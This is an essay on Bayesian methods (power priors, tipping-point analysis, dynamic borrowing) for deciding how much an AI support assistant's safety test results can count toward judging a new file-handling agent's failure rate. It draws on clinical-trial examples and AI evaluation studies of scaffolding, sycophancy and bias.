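| 1.5% | 0.21 | 414 | 522 | 98% |
| 2% | 0.074 | 148 | 160 | 79% |
| 3% | 0.026 | 53 | 54 | 48% |
| 10% | 0.0035 | 7 | 7 | 24% |

A company that assumes its agent is nearly as safe as the support assistant will borrow heavily and conclude that the agent is safe. If it assumes the agent is much worse, it will borrow almost nothing and learn little from its 2,000 tests. Reznik presents the formula as a way to replace tuning with measurement, and suggests estimating D from the spread among several earlier studies or from the scenarios planned for a sensitivity analysis. But a new kind of deployment may have no earlier studies to compare.

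The company can partly avoid this circularity by entering a range of possible failure rates. Because the loss rises in proportion to D, the best single weight under uncertainty is the one calculated from the average D. For normally distributed data, if true rates vary between contexts with variance τ², the average D is τ²/σ₀² and Reznik's formula becomes Chen and Ibrahim's formula, which *ANPP* (2024) calls a guide value for the weight.

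Averaging D gives bad scenarios a lot of influence. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent fails 1.5% of the time and a 10% chance that it fails 10% of the time. The best borrowed sample size is then 61 tests, compared with 414 if the company were certain of the 1.5% rate. Averaging the two scenarios' weights instead would give a misleading 373 tests.

The loss is fairly flat around its minimum. Using c times the best weight adds (d/2)(c − 1 − ln c) nats, so borrowing twice too much adds only 0.15. Larger errors matter more when they lead to overborrowing. Borrowing ten times too little adds 0.70 nats, but borrowing ten times too much adds 3.35, which makes the actual results about 28 times less probable under the company's predictions. Reznik's conclusion that an estimate of D correct to an order of magnitude is enough is therefore too generous when the error leads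 to overborrowing, and the company should borrow less when in doubt.

Changing the weight can also change the deployment decision even when it has little effect on predictive loss. If the agent's true rate is 2%, the best weight is 0.074 and the company can't deploy. Doubling that weight barely affects the predictions, but it raises the probability that the rate is below 3% from 79% to just over 95%, so the agent passes.

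The loss does not depend on the company's 3% limit. If the agent's true rate were 0.5%, the support tests would make it look worse than it is, and the formula would set the weight at 0.11. If the true rate were 1.5%, the support tests would make the agent look better than it is, and the formula would set the weight at 0.21. A safety reviewer would probably want the lower weight when the support tests make the agent look better than it is. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) use other objectives in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*. They treat the weight as uncertain and choose its prior by either Kullback–Leibler divergence or mean squared error, but neither criterion gives extra importance to a false pass.

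The formula is also an approximation for large samples. Reznik's general proof requires many borrowed observations and many more target observations, but the company has only 50 agent tests and might borrow hundreds. This is somewhat less of a concern for pass/fail data, where a further theorem shows that when the two rates are close, the same weight is best for every successive target test. The company therefore does not need to know how many agent tests it will run. It also gains nothing by lowering the weight as agent results arrive, because the influence of a fixed prior already fades at the right speed.

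But 1% and 10% are not close, and none of the exact checks used rates near 1%. That theorem's version of the formula replaces D with a measure based on the squared difference between the rates. It gives borrowed sample sizes of 456, 179, 70 and 11 for the four rows of the table, instead of 414, 148, 53 and 7. The figures are accurate enough to distinguish 50 borrowed tests from 400, but not 50 from 70.

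### Finding the weight at which the decision changes

In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst calculates the smallest weight at which the decision would change, and others then judge whether borrowing that much is reasonable. The method has become common in submissions to regulators, according to *NP-LEAP* (2026). *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) notes that an international guideline on paediatric extrapolation refers to it.

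Best, Price and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*. A trial of the asthma drug mepolizumab included 551 adults but only 25 adolescents. Adolescents on the drug had 33% fewer attacks than those on placebo, but the 95% interval ran from 83% fewer to 168% more. Best and colleagues built a prior that gave some weight to the adult result and the rest to a vague alternative, then raised the adult weight in steps of 0.05. The interval first excluded no effect when the adult weight reached 0.70.

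That weight is the prior probability that the drug works similarly in adolescents and adults. A reader who finds 70% reasonable, given what is known about the disease, can accept the conclusion, and a more sceptical reader can reject it without disputing the calculation. The tipping point also depends on the new data, and would have been 0.95 if the adolescents on the drug had suffered 25% more attacks than those on placebo. All four authors worked for GSK, which funded the trial, so it helps that readers can choose their own weight.

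In DINAMO, empagliflozin met the criterion for success at every weight on the adult-based prior, including zero. Linagliptin met it only at weights of at least 0.542, and it passed because the team had fixed the weight at 0.65 in advance. Sailer and colleagues acknowledge that this took substantial borrowing, and their design had an 18.5% chance of passing linagliptin if the drug did not work. The manufacturer sought approval of empagliflozin for ages 10 to 17, while the FDA's statistical review of linagliptin lists "No proposed indication".

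These weights are probabilities that the old data apply, so they aren't comparable with the company's a₀. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) warns that tipping weights have different meanings even across closely related methods. Borrowed sample size is a better basis for comparison.

At the tipping point of 0.147, the company would borrow about 294 support tests. If the agent had failed once in its 50 tests instead of twice, the tipping point would have been about 0.10, and with three failures it would have been about 0.19. By Reznik's formula, 0.147 is the best weight if the agent's true failure rate is about 1.6%, and higher weights are best only if the rate is between about 0.6% and 1.6%. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether the agent's failure rate is likely to be that close to the support assistant's, which the agent's two failures don't rule out.

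Best and colleagues say that fixing the weight in advance makes the main analysis more credible, even when a tipping-point analysis accompanies it. The FDA likewise asks for a prior fixed in advance, together with planned sensitivity analyses that vary the strength of borrowing. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024), however, describes Best and colleagues' proposal as using the tipping point itself, the smallest weight that shows a benefit, provided that it represents a reasonable degree of similarity. The risk with this method is that experts who already know which weight the company needs may judge it reasonable because the company needs it.

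A sensitivity analysis should also vary the beliefs behind the weight. Suppose the company is almost certain that the agent fails 1.5% of the time. That belief would justify a weight of 0.21, at which the agent passes comfortably. If the company allows even a 0.7% chance that the true rate is 10%, the best weight drops to the tipping point.

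## Measuring how alike two deployment contexts are

The company can justify a weight of 0.15 only if it has reason to think that the agent fails about as often as the support assistant. So far it has had to guess how alike the two are. To measure this, it first has to decide what to compare, because "similar" can mean at least three things.

Two contexts have similar inputs if users ask for similar tasks and the system has similar tools. They have similar outcomes if the system fails about equally often in both, and similar causes of failure if it fails for the same reasons. Contexts can be similar in one of these ways but not in another. For example, if the support assistant reveals personal data in 1% of its tasks and the agent deletes the wrong file in 1% of its tasks, the two failure rates match only by coincidence.

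| What is alike | How to measure it | What the company needs from the agent | How it sets the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare tasks, users and tools | Descriptions of its tasks | Each support test gets its own weight |
| Outcomes | Run the same tests in both contexts | Graded results | The difference in failure rates gives one weight for all support tests |
| Causes | Remove a suspected cause and test again | Graded results and an explanation of the failures | The company borrows only for causes that both contexts share |

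Inputs are the cheapest to compare, because nobody has to grade a single agent run.

### Weighting each old test by its resemblance to the new tasks

Golchi and Morita (2026), in *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing*, use inputs to decide how much each outside patient should count. Their example is a trial that compared two drug combinations for gastric cancer. They wanted to know the effect in patients whose cancer had come back, but these made up only 23% of the trial. Two other studies had treated such patients, one with each combination. Because those patients might differ from the trial's in other ways, Golchi and Morita give each of them a separate weight:

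π(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) × ∏ f(θ; dₙ)^ωₙ

Here f(θ; dₙ) is the likelihood of the data on outside patient n, and ωₙ is that patient's weight. If all the weights are equal, this is an ordinary power prior.

One way to calculate an outside patient's weight is to fit a probability distribution to each characteristic of the patients in the new trial, work out how probable the outside patient's value is under each distribution, and multiply the results. An outside patient who would be typical of the new trial therefore counts for more than an unusual one.

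The company could do the same with its support tests. Suppose it records whether each task involves a document, and whether the user wants the model to change something or only to answer a question. Of the 50 agent tests, 38 involve a document and 38 ask for a change. With a uniform prior for each feature, the probability that the next agent task involves a document is 39/52, or 0.75, and the probability that it asks for a change is the same. A support test with both features therefore gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.75, and one with neither gets 0.25 × 0.25.

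| Features of the support test | Tests | Failures | Weight of each test | Tests borrowed | Failures borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and change | 80 | 4 | 0.5625 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Only one of them | 320 | 6 | 0.1875 | 60 | 1.125 |
| Neither | 1,600 | 10 | 0.0625 | 100 | 0.625 |
| All | 2,000 | 20 | | 205 | 4 |

Adding the agent's own results gives Beta(7, 250) and a 65% probability that its failure rate is below 3%. A single weight of 0.1025 would also borrow 205 tests but would give a probability of 88%. The results differ because the failure rate was 5% on the support tests that most resemble agent tasks and only 0.6% on those that least resemble them. Individual weights therefore raise the failure rate among the borrowed tests to about 2%, whereas a single weight leaves it at 1%.

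However, almost half of the borrowed tests come from the 1,600 that have neither feature. Golchi and Morita warn that their weights protect against bias only if the outside data set is about as large as the new one or smaller, since many observations with tiny weights can still add up. The company's source is 40 times as large as its target. In such cases, Golchi and Morita drop the lowest-scoring observations until the remaining weights add up to no more than the number of new observations. For the company that limit is 50, so only the 80 tests with both features remain, and they count as 45 tests. The probability then falls to about 13%, lower than the 20% from the agent's own tests alone.

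The result depends heavily on which features the company records. If it added a third feature that half of the agent tests have, every weight would halve, even if the feature had nothing to do with safety. Golchi and Morita recommend matching on characteristics that predict the outcome, but leaving out those that define the group of interest. Matching on recurrence, for instance, would have reduced the weight of the patients they wanted to add. For the same reason, a company that wants to know how its agent handles manipulative requests, and has few of them in its agent tests, should not match on manipulation.

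### Why alike inputs do not guarantee alike failure rates

Machine-learning theory has a well-known result about moving from one kind of data to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, considered a classifier, such as a spam filter, that learns from one source of data and then has to work on another. They proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

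The distance d measures how easily rules related to the classifier's own can tell the old inputs from the new ones. Half of d ranges from 0, if the rules can't tell the inputs apart at all, to 1, if they always can. Estimating d requires only the inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single rule of the classifier's kind could achieve on the old and new data. It is large if the same input calls for different answers in the two contexts. Estimating λ requires the right answers for some of the new data, so people who rely on the bound usually have to assume that λ is small.

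The same reasoning applies to the company. The agent's failure rate differs from the support assistant's for two reasons:

- **The tasks are different.** This effect is the rate at which the support assistant would fail on the agent's tasks, minus the rate at which it fails on support tasks.
- **The surroundings are different.** This effect is the rate at which the agent fails on its tasks, minus the rate at which the support assistant would fail on the same ones.

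The two effects add up exactly to the difference between the failure rates. Comparing inputs, for example with Golchi and Morita's weights, can limit or estimate the effect of the tasks. But no support test shows how the model behaves with the agent's tools and permissions, so support tests can't limit or estimate the effect of the surroundings.

Even the part that the company can measure is of little use as a guarantee. Suppose the surroundings made no difference and the support failure rate were 1%. The bound would then guarantee a failure rate below 3% for the agent only if the distance between the two sets of tasks were less than 2 percentage points. At such a small distance, a program that guessed whether a task came from support or from the agent would be right at most 51% of the time on an even mix of the two. Real support tickets and file-handling tasks are much easier to tell apart.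 The bound allows for the worst case, in which the system fails on every task that is new, and the true effect is probably far smaller.

Contexts can also differ in important ways that don't show up in the input. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate the health and financial advice of three models on a scale from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a description of the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same answers dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The gap remained when the question included up to five personal details, chosen by how likely users were to disclose them or how relevant professionals thought they were. The study was exploratory and did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Still, a company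 that offers its assistant to people in debt could do more harm than before even if it sees the same questions and answers.

### Running the same tests in both contexts

To measure the effect of the surroundings, evaluators have to give a model the same tasks in both contexts and grade the results. Gringras (2026) did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* with the February 2026 versions of six models, testing each one directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work). In the ReAct scaffold, the model can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the answers.

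The questions came from four benchmarks, which test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, poor judgement about which requests to refuse, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored answers:

| Scaffold | Safe answers | Change from direct use, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
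| None (direct use) | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Before the study, Gringras had set 2 points as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision, and the ReAct and multi-agent results stayed within that margin. This doesn't justify borrowing freely between direct use and these two scaffolds when the failure being measured is rare. Two points is a small difference on a benchmark with a 76% score, but for the company it is the whole distance between the support assistant's 1% and the 3% limit.

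The averages also hide large differences between models. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's overall score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 15.1, but slightly raised the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4. The contrast was greatest on the sycophancy test, where Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 improved by 18.8 on the same questions.

These results are easy to convert into weights. Opus 4.6 gave sycophantic answers to 51.0% of the questions directly and 67.8% through map-reduce. Treating direct use as the source,

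D = 0.51 ln(0.51/0.678) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.322) ≈ 0.061

With 500 source tests, Reznik's formula gives a weight of 1/(2 × 500 × 0.061 + 1), or about 0.016, so the 500 direct tests count as 8 map-reduce tests. The same calculation for each model that took the sycophancy test, assuming 500 direct tests, gives:

| Model | Sycophantic answers, direct | Sycophantic answers, map-reduce | D | Direct tests worth borrowing, of 500 |
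|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 67.8% | 0.061 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 54.2% | 0.0022 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 69.6% | 0.0041 | 99 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 67.8% | 66.6% | 0.0003 | 377 |
| Llama 4 | 89.0% | 70.2% | 0.102 | 5 |
| Average of the five | 66.2% | 65.8% | 0.00004 | 483 |

The three middle values of D are rough, because two separate samples of 500 with the same true rate would give a D of about 0.002 on average by chance. The values for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 are far too large to be due to chance alone.

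An evaluator who relied on the average score would borrow 483 of Opus 4.6's 500 direct tests. If they then ran 50 tests through map-reduce and saw exactly the true rate of 67.8% sycophantic answers, their estimate would be 53%. Similarity on average therefore doesn't justify borrowing for a particular model. For a new model with no map-reduce results, the average of the five models' D values is a much better guide than the D of their average scores, because D is never negative and so changes in opposite directions can't cancel out as they do in an average score. The average D is 0.034, which would justify borrowing about 14 tests.

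D also picks up changes in the test itself. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. From multiple-choice to open-ended form, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the share of safe answers on the bias test rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form, but Opus 4.6 did best in open-ended form. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the others, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. A company that tests its assistant in one format and its agent in another will therefore measure such a gap as a difference between the contexts.

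The study is only a partial guide to real agents. It tested scaffolds on benchmark questions, with no access to anyone's files and no ability to do damage. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding it reduces the average effect of map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### Finding out why the system fails

Map-reduce lowered the scores at least partly by changing the question format. When it split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the answer options out of the smaller questions. Gringras tested this explanation on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions by putting the options back:

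| Model | Safe answers of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

For Opus 4.6, this one change recovered 91% of the loss. By Reznik's formula, that raises the number of direct tests worth borrowing from 5 to about 115 of the 200. Somebody who knows why two contexts differ can make them more alike, or borrow only where the cause is absent. But the cause may differ between models. Restoring the options did nothing for Llama 4, for which the direct tests are still worth about 29. The repair also included an instruction to consider the options, and that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

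The sycophancy results may have another explanation. Some of the smaller questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, and others left them out. Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy on 18.7% of questions when these details were repeated and 46.0% when they were left out. Llama 4 did so on 12.4% and 35.8%. Used directly, Opus 4.6 had scored 49.0% and Llama 4 had scored 11.0%. The same mechanism could therefore have lowered Opus 4.6's score and raised Llama 4's, depending on how each model behaved when used directly. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and the questions that led a model to mention the user's opinions may have been harder in other ways.

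Sorting failures by cause could greatly change how useful the support tests are to the company. Suppose both agent failures came from overwriting files, which the support assistant cannot do. The agent's own tests are then the only evidence about that risk. Based on those tests, there is a 20% probability that overwriting alone happens in fewer than 3% of tasks. However much the company borrows from the support tests, the probability that the agent's overall failure rate is below 3% cannot exceed 20%.

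Suppose instead that both failures came from revealing personal data, which the support assistant also does. The company could then count all 2,000 support tests in full for the causes that the two contexts share. It would still have to allow for failures that only agents have, including kinds nobody has thought of. With a uniform prior, fifty tests without such a failure are still consistent with a rate of several percent. Adding the shared and agent-specific risks gives only about a 62% probability that the total is below 3%, compared with more than 99.9999% when the same results were pooled without regard to cause.

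This approach depends on correct explanations, and two agent failures are little evidence to base them on. But it gives reviewers something concrete to debate, such as whether an assistant without file access could have made the same mistake.

### Evidence that scores carry over

A model's scores on some benchmarks can often be used to predict its scores on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Most combinations of model and benchmark had no score, but where the data were complete, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. They used this pattern to predict missing scores. Given a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error on its other scores was 3.93 points. For 27 models newer than the data used to predict them, the median error was 4.83 points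 with five known scores.

If the errors followed a normal distribution, a median error of 3.93 percentage points would correspond to a standard deviation of 5.8 points. For a test that a model passes half the time, a prediction with this error is about as informative as 74 actual tests. For a failure rate of 3%, it would be about as informative as only 9 tests. The second figure may be too low, because the method works on a log-odds scale, which tends to make errors in percentage points smaller near 0 and 100%. But the company would need to know the error for rare failures before relying on such a prediction.

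Similarity can also be useful without anyone having to trust it. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use older models' results to predict how a new model would do on each question of a benchmark. They then run the new model on a random sample of the questions and add the average difference between actual and predicted scores to the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction on all questions + average of (actual − predicted) on the sampled questions

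If the predictions are too optimistic by 10 points, the second term is about −10 and removes the error. Good predictions make the differences small and steady, which makes the estimate more precise. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is about as precise as one from the sample alone. Across five benchmarks, the method narrowed confidence intervals by up to 30%, about as much as doubling the number of tests would. A power prior has no such correction, so a wrong assumption about similarity biases the estimate until new tests outweigh it.

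The company could try this with one model in two contexts by running the agent's tasks through the support assistant too, but only for tasks that make sense without file access. The method's guarantees also hold only for large samples, and 50 tests with 2 failures are too few to estimate the correction well.

Safety scores may not be as predictable as capability scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data come mostly from tests of maths, coding, tool use and knowledge, and models that are good at one tend to be good at the others. Song and colleagues also measured capability when they predicted agent scores from cheaper tests. Whether a model flatters its users or refuses a dangerous request depends more on choices its developer made in training, so there is less reason to expect one or two factors to explain safety scores.

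In the scaffolding study, Gringras estimated how reliably a model's average safety score across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (ways of using the model) would distinguish it from other models if somebody chose different benchmarks and scaffolds. The reliability was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only five models, however, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so predictability could be very poor or very good. Gringras also cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between safety benchmarks and general capability. Scores on those benchmarks may well be predictable, but partly because they measure capability.

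### Using an older model's results as a prior

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, came closer to the company's situation by using old results as a Bayesian prior. They suggested that results from an earlier version of each model might reduce the number of new trials needed to rank the updated models. They tested this on simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins representing 30 questions. To simulate an update, they slightly changed the distribution from which they drew each model's chances of success. The old and new rankings of eight such models were usually close, but they differed in about 86% of the simulations.

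The old results improved the ranking when there were only a few new trials per question. As new trials accumulated, a large prior began to hurt, and with 16 old trials per question the ranking ended up less accurate than with none. Hariri and colleagues counted every old trial in full, so the borrowed sample size was the number of old trials. Their set-up implies a D of roughly 0.07, and at that value the best number of undiscounted old trials under Reznik's theory is about 7 per question. Reznik's criterion is the quality of predictions rather than rankings, but 16 is too many by either criterion.

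The simulation shows that the mathematics works as expected, but it doesn't show that real model updates behave like slightly altered coins. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tried a similar prior on real models. It used a model's results under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, to help estimate its results when it chooses words partly at random. The prior made the rankings steadier when the two settings agreed, but could bias the rankings when the settings disagreed. The paper therefore recommends comparing the settings on a small pilot sample before using such a prior.

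A small pilot can reveal a large disagreement on tests that models pass about half the time, but it is much less informative about rare failures. If the company used its 50 agent tests as a pilot and the agent really failed 3% of the time, three times as often as the support assistant, the pilot would have a 56% chance of showing at most one failure.

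## Letting the new test results set the weight

The company could use its 50 agent tests to help choose the discount weight. The support tests should count for more if the agent fails about as often as the support assistant, and for less if it fails much more often. Statisticians call this dynamic borrowing. It replaces some of the judgement made in advance with evidence, but the company then has to use the same 50 tests both to estimate the agent's failure rate and to decide how far the support tests apply to the agent.

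### Giving the weight its own prior

A Bayesian can treat the weight a₀ as one more unknown. The analyst gives it a prior, such as a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, and the agent tests update it together with the failure rate θ. The original version of this idea simply multiplies everything together:

π(θ, a₀ | D₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ) × π(a₀)

The result depends on how the analyst records the support tests. Suppose one analyst records all 2,000 results in order, and another records only that 20 of them failed. The first record has probability θ²⁰(1 − θ)¹⁹⁸⁰. The second is about 4 × 10⁴⁷ times more probable, because the 20 failures could have occurred in that many different orders. This factor doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels out when the weight is fixed. When the weight is unknown, the factor remains as (4 × 10⁴⁷)^a₀, which strongly favours high weights.

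With uniform priors and the same agent results, the first analyst gets an average weight of about 0.007 and the second gets about 0.13. The first puts the probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3% at 27%, and the second puts it at 66%. Han, Ye and Wang describe the general problem in *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022), which is that multiplying the likelihood by a constant c changes the posterior by a factor of c^a₀. In *A note on the power prior* (2009), Neuenschwander, Branson and Spiegelhalter had already called this way of estimating the weight inappropriate.

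Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, point out a related symptom of the original version, in which the old data alone change the distribution of the weight before anyone has collected new data. That makes no sense, because the support tests cannot show how similar the agent is.

The repair is to divide by the total area under the discounted likelihood:

π(θ, a₀ | D₀) = π(a₀) × L(θ | D₀)^a₀ π₀(θ) / C(a₀), where C(a₀) = ∫ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ π₀(θ) dθ

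Any constant in the likelihood now appears in both the numerator and C(a₀), and cancels. This is the normalized power prior, which Duan and colleagues published in 2006. It goes back to *A Modified Bayesian Power Prior Approach with Applications in Water Quality Evaluation* (2005), a dissertation about combining a few water samples with older data or data from neighbouring stations. In many models the analyst has to approximate C(a₀) numerically, a problem that *On the normalized power prior* (2020) studies in detail. For pass/fail tests, C(a₀) has an exact formula.

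### What two failures reveal about the weight

With the normalized version, the agent tests favour the weights that predicted them best. For each weight, the power prior gives a distribution of failure rates, and averaging over that distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly 2 failures in 50 tests:

| Discount weight a₀ | Support tests borrowed | Probability of 2 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
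| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 300 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.08 |

The new results are less than twice as probable at a weight of 0.05 as at full weight, even though the company could easily deploy the agent at full weight and could not deploy it at 0.05. The difference in probability is this small because 2 failures in 50 are only about 3.4 times as likely at a true failure rate of 3% as at 1%.

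Only the weight of zero predicts the agent's results poorly. With no borrowing, the uniform initial prior gives every number of failures from 0 to 50 the same probability, 1/51. Almost any source with a low failure rate would have led to a better prediction, so the poor result at zero has little to do with the support tests in particular.

The weight has a uniform prior with a mean of 0.50, and the two failures lower its average to about 0.46. If the agent had passed all 50 tests, the average would have risen to 0.52. At an average weight of 0.46, the company still borrows about 900 support tests on average, and the probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3% is 93%.

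That is just short of the required 95%. A prior on the weight that leans mildly towards high weights, Beta(2, 1), gives 99%, and one that leans equally mildly towards low weights, Beta(1, 2), gives 89%. The company now has to choose a distribution of weights instead of a single weight, and this choice still decides whether it can deploy.

A uniform prior on the weight carries an assumption about how much failure rates vary between contexts. *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Shen, Psioda and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for normally distributed data, each prior on the weight corresponds to a prior on the variance between contexts. With 2,000 support tests, a uniform prior implies a 50% probability that τ, the standard deviation of failure rates between contexts, is below about 0.16 percentage points. With 20,000 tests, the median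 of τ would be 0.05 points. I doubt that anyone at the company believes the failure rates of a support assistant and an agent with file access differ so little. If the company expected a τ of about 1 point, it should centre the prior near a weight of 0.02.

### Why perfect agreement never leads to full pooling

More agent tests would help, but only to a limited extent. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023) proved that, for normally distributed data, the weight does not approach 1 even when the new data match the old perfectly and both samples grow without limit. They showed that approximately the same holds for pass/fail data. If the weight's prior is Beta(p, q), its posterior gets no closer to 1 than Beta(p + ½, q). With a uniform prior, the average weight can rise from 0.50 to at most 0.60.

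To see why, suppose the company has tested the agent so often that it knows its failure rate exactly. The support for a given weight is then the height of the power prior at that failure rate. For a large source this height is proportional to

√a₀ × exp(−a₀N₀D)

where N₀ is the number of source tests and D is the divergence between the two contexts from Reznik's formula. If they have the same failure rate, D is zero and only √a₀ remains. A higher weight makes the prior narrower and therefore taller at the right value, but only by a square root. Full weight gets just 1.4 times as much support as half weight, however many tests the company runs.

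If the company ran 2,000 agent tests and saw 20 failures, the average weight would rise only to about 0.58. Pawel and colleagues give a medical example in which two trials compared the same two drugs for diarrhoea caused by the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. The risk ratio was 1.17 in the older trial and 1.16 in the newer one, with more than 500 patients in each, yet the distribution of the weight hardly moved from uniform.

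Pawel and colleagues suggest an intuition based on hierarchical models. The weight expresses how much true rates vary between data sets, and two data sets provide only one difference from which to estimate that variation. Thousands of tests can measure that difference precisely, but we would need more data sets to learn whether such differences are usually small.

Agreement between two sets of results supports a high weight more strongly when it covers several quantities. Shen and colleagues extended the result to regression models, where a single weight can apply to many parameters at once. With two samples of equal size that agree perfectly, full weight gets 1.2 times as much support as half weight if there is one parameter, and 7.6 times as much if there are ten. A company that compared its contexts on ten kinds of failure could therefore learn more about the weight than one that compared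 only the total. However, Shen and colleagues warn that this may also make the method sensitive to overfitting.

The practical loss from never fully pooling is small. By Reznik's measure, using a weight of a₀ when two contexts are identical loses ½(ln(1/a₀) − (1 − a₀)) nats. For a weight of 0.6, the loss is 0.06 nats, so the predictions give the actual results a probability about 5% lower than they could. Reznik calls the failure to reach full weight a genuine loss, but a company deciding about safety can accept it.

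### Why any lasting difference drives the weight to zero

Shen and colleagues also proved that if the two contexts differ by a fixed amount while both samples grow in proportion, the distribution of the weight shrinks to a single point at zero. This holds for any difference, even one too small to matter in practice.

The formula for the height of the prior shows this too. When D is above zero, the exponential factor penalises high weights more and more as N₀ grows, and eventually outweighs the square root. With enough data, a company would end up discarding a source that fails 1.01% of the time as a guide to a target that fails 1% of the time, which seems alarming at first.

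Reznik instead takes the theorem to mean that the weight on a source should shrink towards zero as the source grows, because the number of tests worth borrowing has a ceiling. The formula supports this reading. With a uniform prior and a large source, the most probable weight is 1/(2N₀D), which gives a borrowed sample size of 1/(2D), exactly Reznik's ceiling. If the support assistant fails 1% of the time and the agent 1.5%, the ceiling is 522 tests, whether the company has run 200,000 support tests or 2 million.

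But the average weight is three times the most probable one, because the distribution has a long tail towards high weights. An analyst who uses the whole distribution, as the method intends, therefore borrows the equivalent of about 1,570 tests on average. So the weight falls at the right rate, but a uniform prior leaves it too high for the best predictions.

The weight can also fall slowly. Pawel and colleagues considered a target that is known exactly and lies three standard errors from the source's estimate. Most researchers would call that a clear conflict, but the most probable weight is still about 0.1. For the company's support tests, three standard errors are about 0.7 percentage points, so the analysis would still borrow more than 200 tests for an agent known to fail 1.7% of the time.

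Neither theorem matters much with only 50 agent tests. The distribution of the weight stays close to its prior unless the agent does very badly. With 5 failures in 50, the average weight would fall to about 0.09, and the probability that the failure rate is below 3% would be about 23%. Using only the agent's own tests, that probability would be 0.4%.

### Other ways to let the data decide

Empirical Bayes uses the single weight that makes the new data most probable and treats it as if the analyst had known it in advance. Unlike the normalized power prior, it can lead to full pooling. For the agent's 2 failures in 50, the weight is about 0.02, so the 2,000 support tests count as 40. With 1 failure the weight would have been 0.16, or 320 tests, and with none it would have been 1, or all 2,000.

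These jumps are far larger than the evidence justifies. With 1 failure, the agent's results have a probability of 0.311 at the chosen weight and 0.307 at full weight, so the data barely support borrowing 320 tests rather than 2,000. Empirical Bayes ignores this uncertainty. Han and colleagues found that it can also fail with some common initial priors that do not integrate to 1, because C(a₀) is then infinite for low weights and the method cannot select them. In their example with 10 old and 10 new measurements, the weight could not fall to 0.1 or below, however much the two samples differed. The company avoids this problem because its uniform initial prior integrates to 1.

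A robust mixture prior, like the one Best and colleagues used for the asthma drug, assumes that the support tests apply to the agent with probability w and that a vague prior applies otherwise. The agent tests then update w by Bayes' rule:

new w = w × z₁ / (w × z₁ + (1 − w) × z₀)

Here z₁ is the probability of the agent's results if the support tests apply in full, and z₀ is their probability under the vague prior. The weight w falls sharply when the agent's results conflict with the support tests. If w starts at 50%, 5 failures in 50 reduce it to about 1%.

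With the actual 2 failures, w, the probability that the support tests are relevant, rises from 50% to 81%, even though the agent failed four times as often as the support assistant. The cause is again the vague prior. A uniform prior implies an average of 25 failures in 50 tests, so 2 failures fit the support assistant's record much better. With Beta(1, 19), a vague prior with a mean failure rate of 5%, w would fall to 36%, and the probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3% would be 58% instead of 84%. The company should choose a vague prior that describes how a plausible bad agent would behave, not one that treats a 90% failure rate as being as likely as any other.

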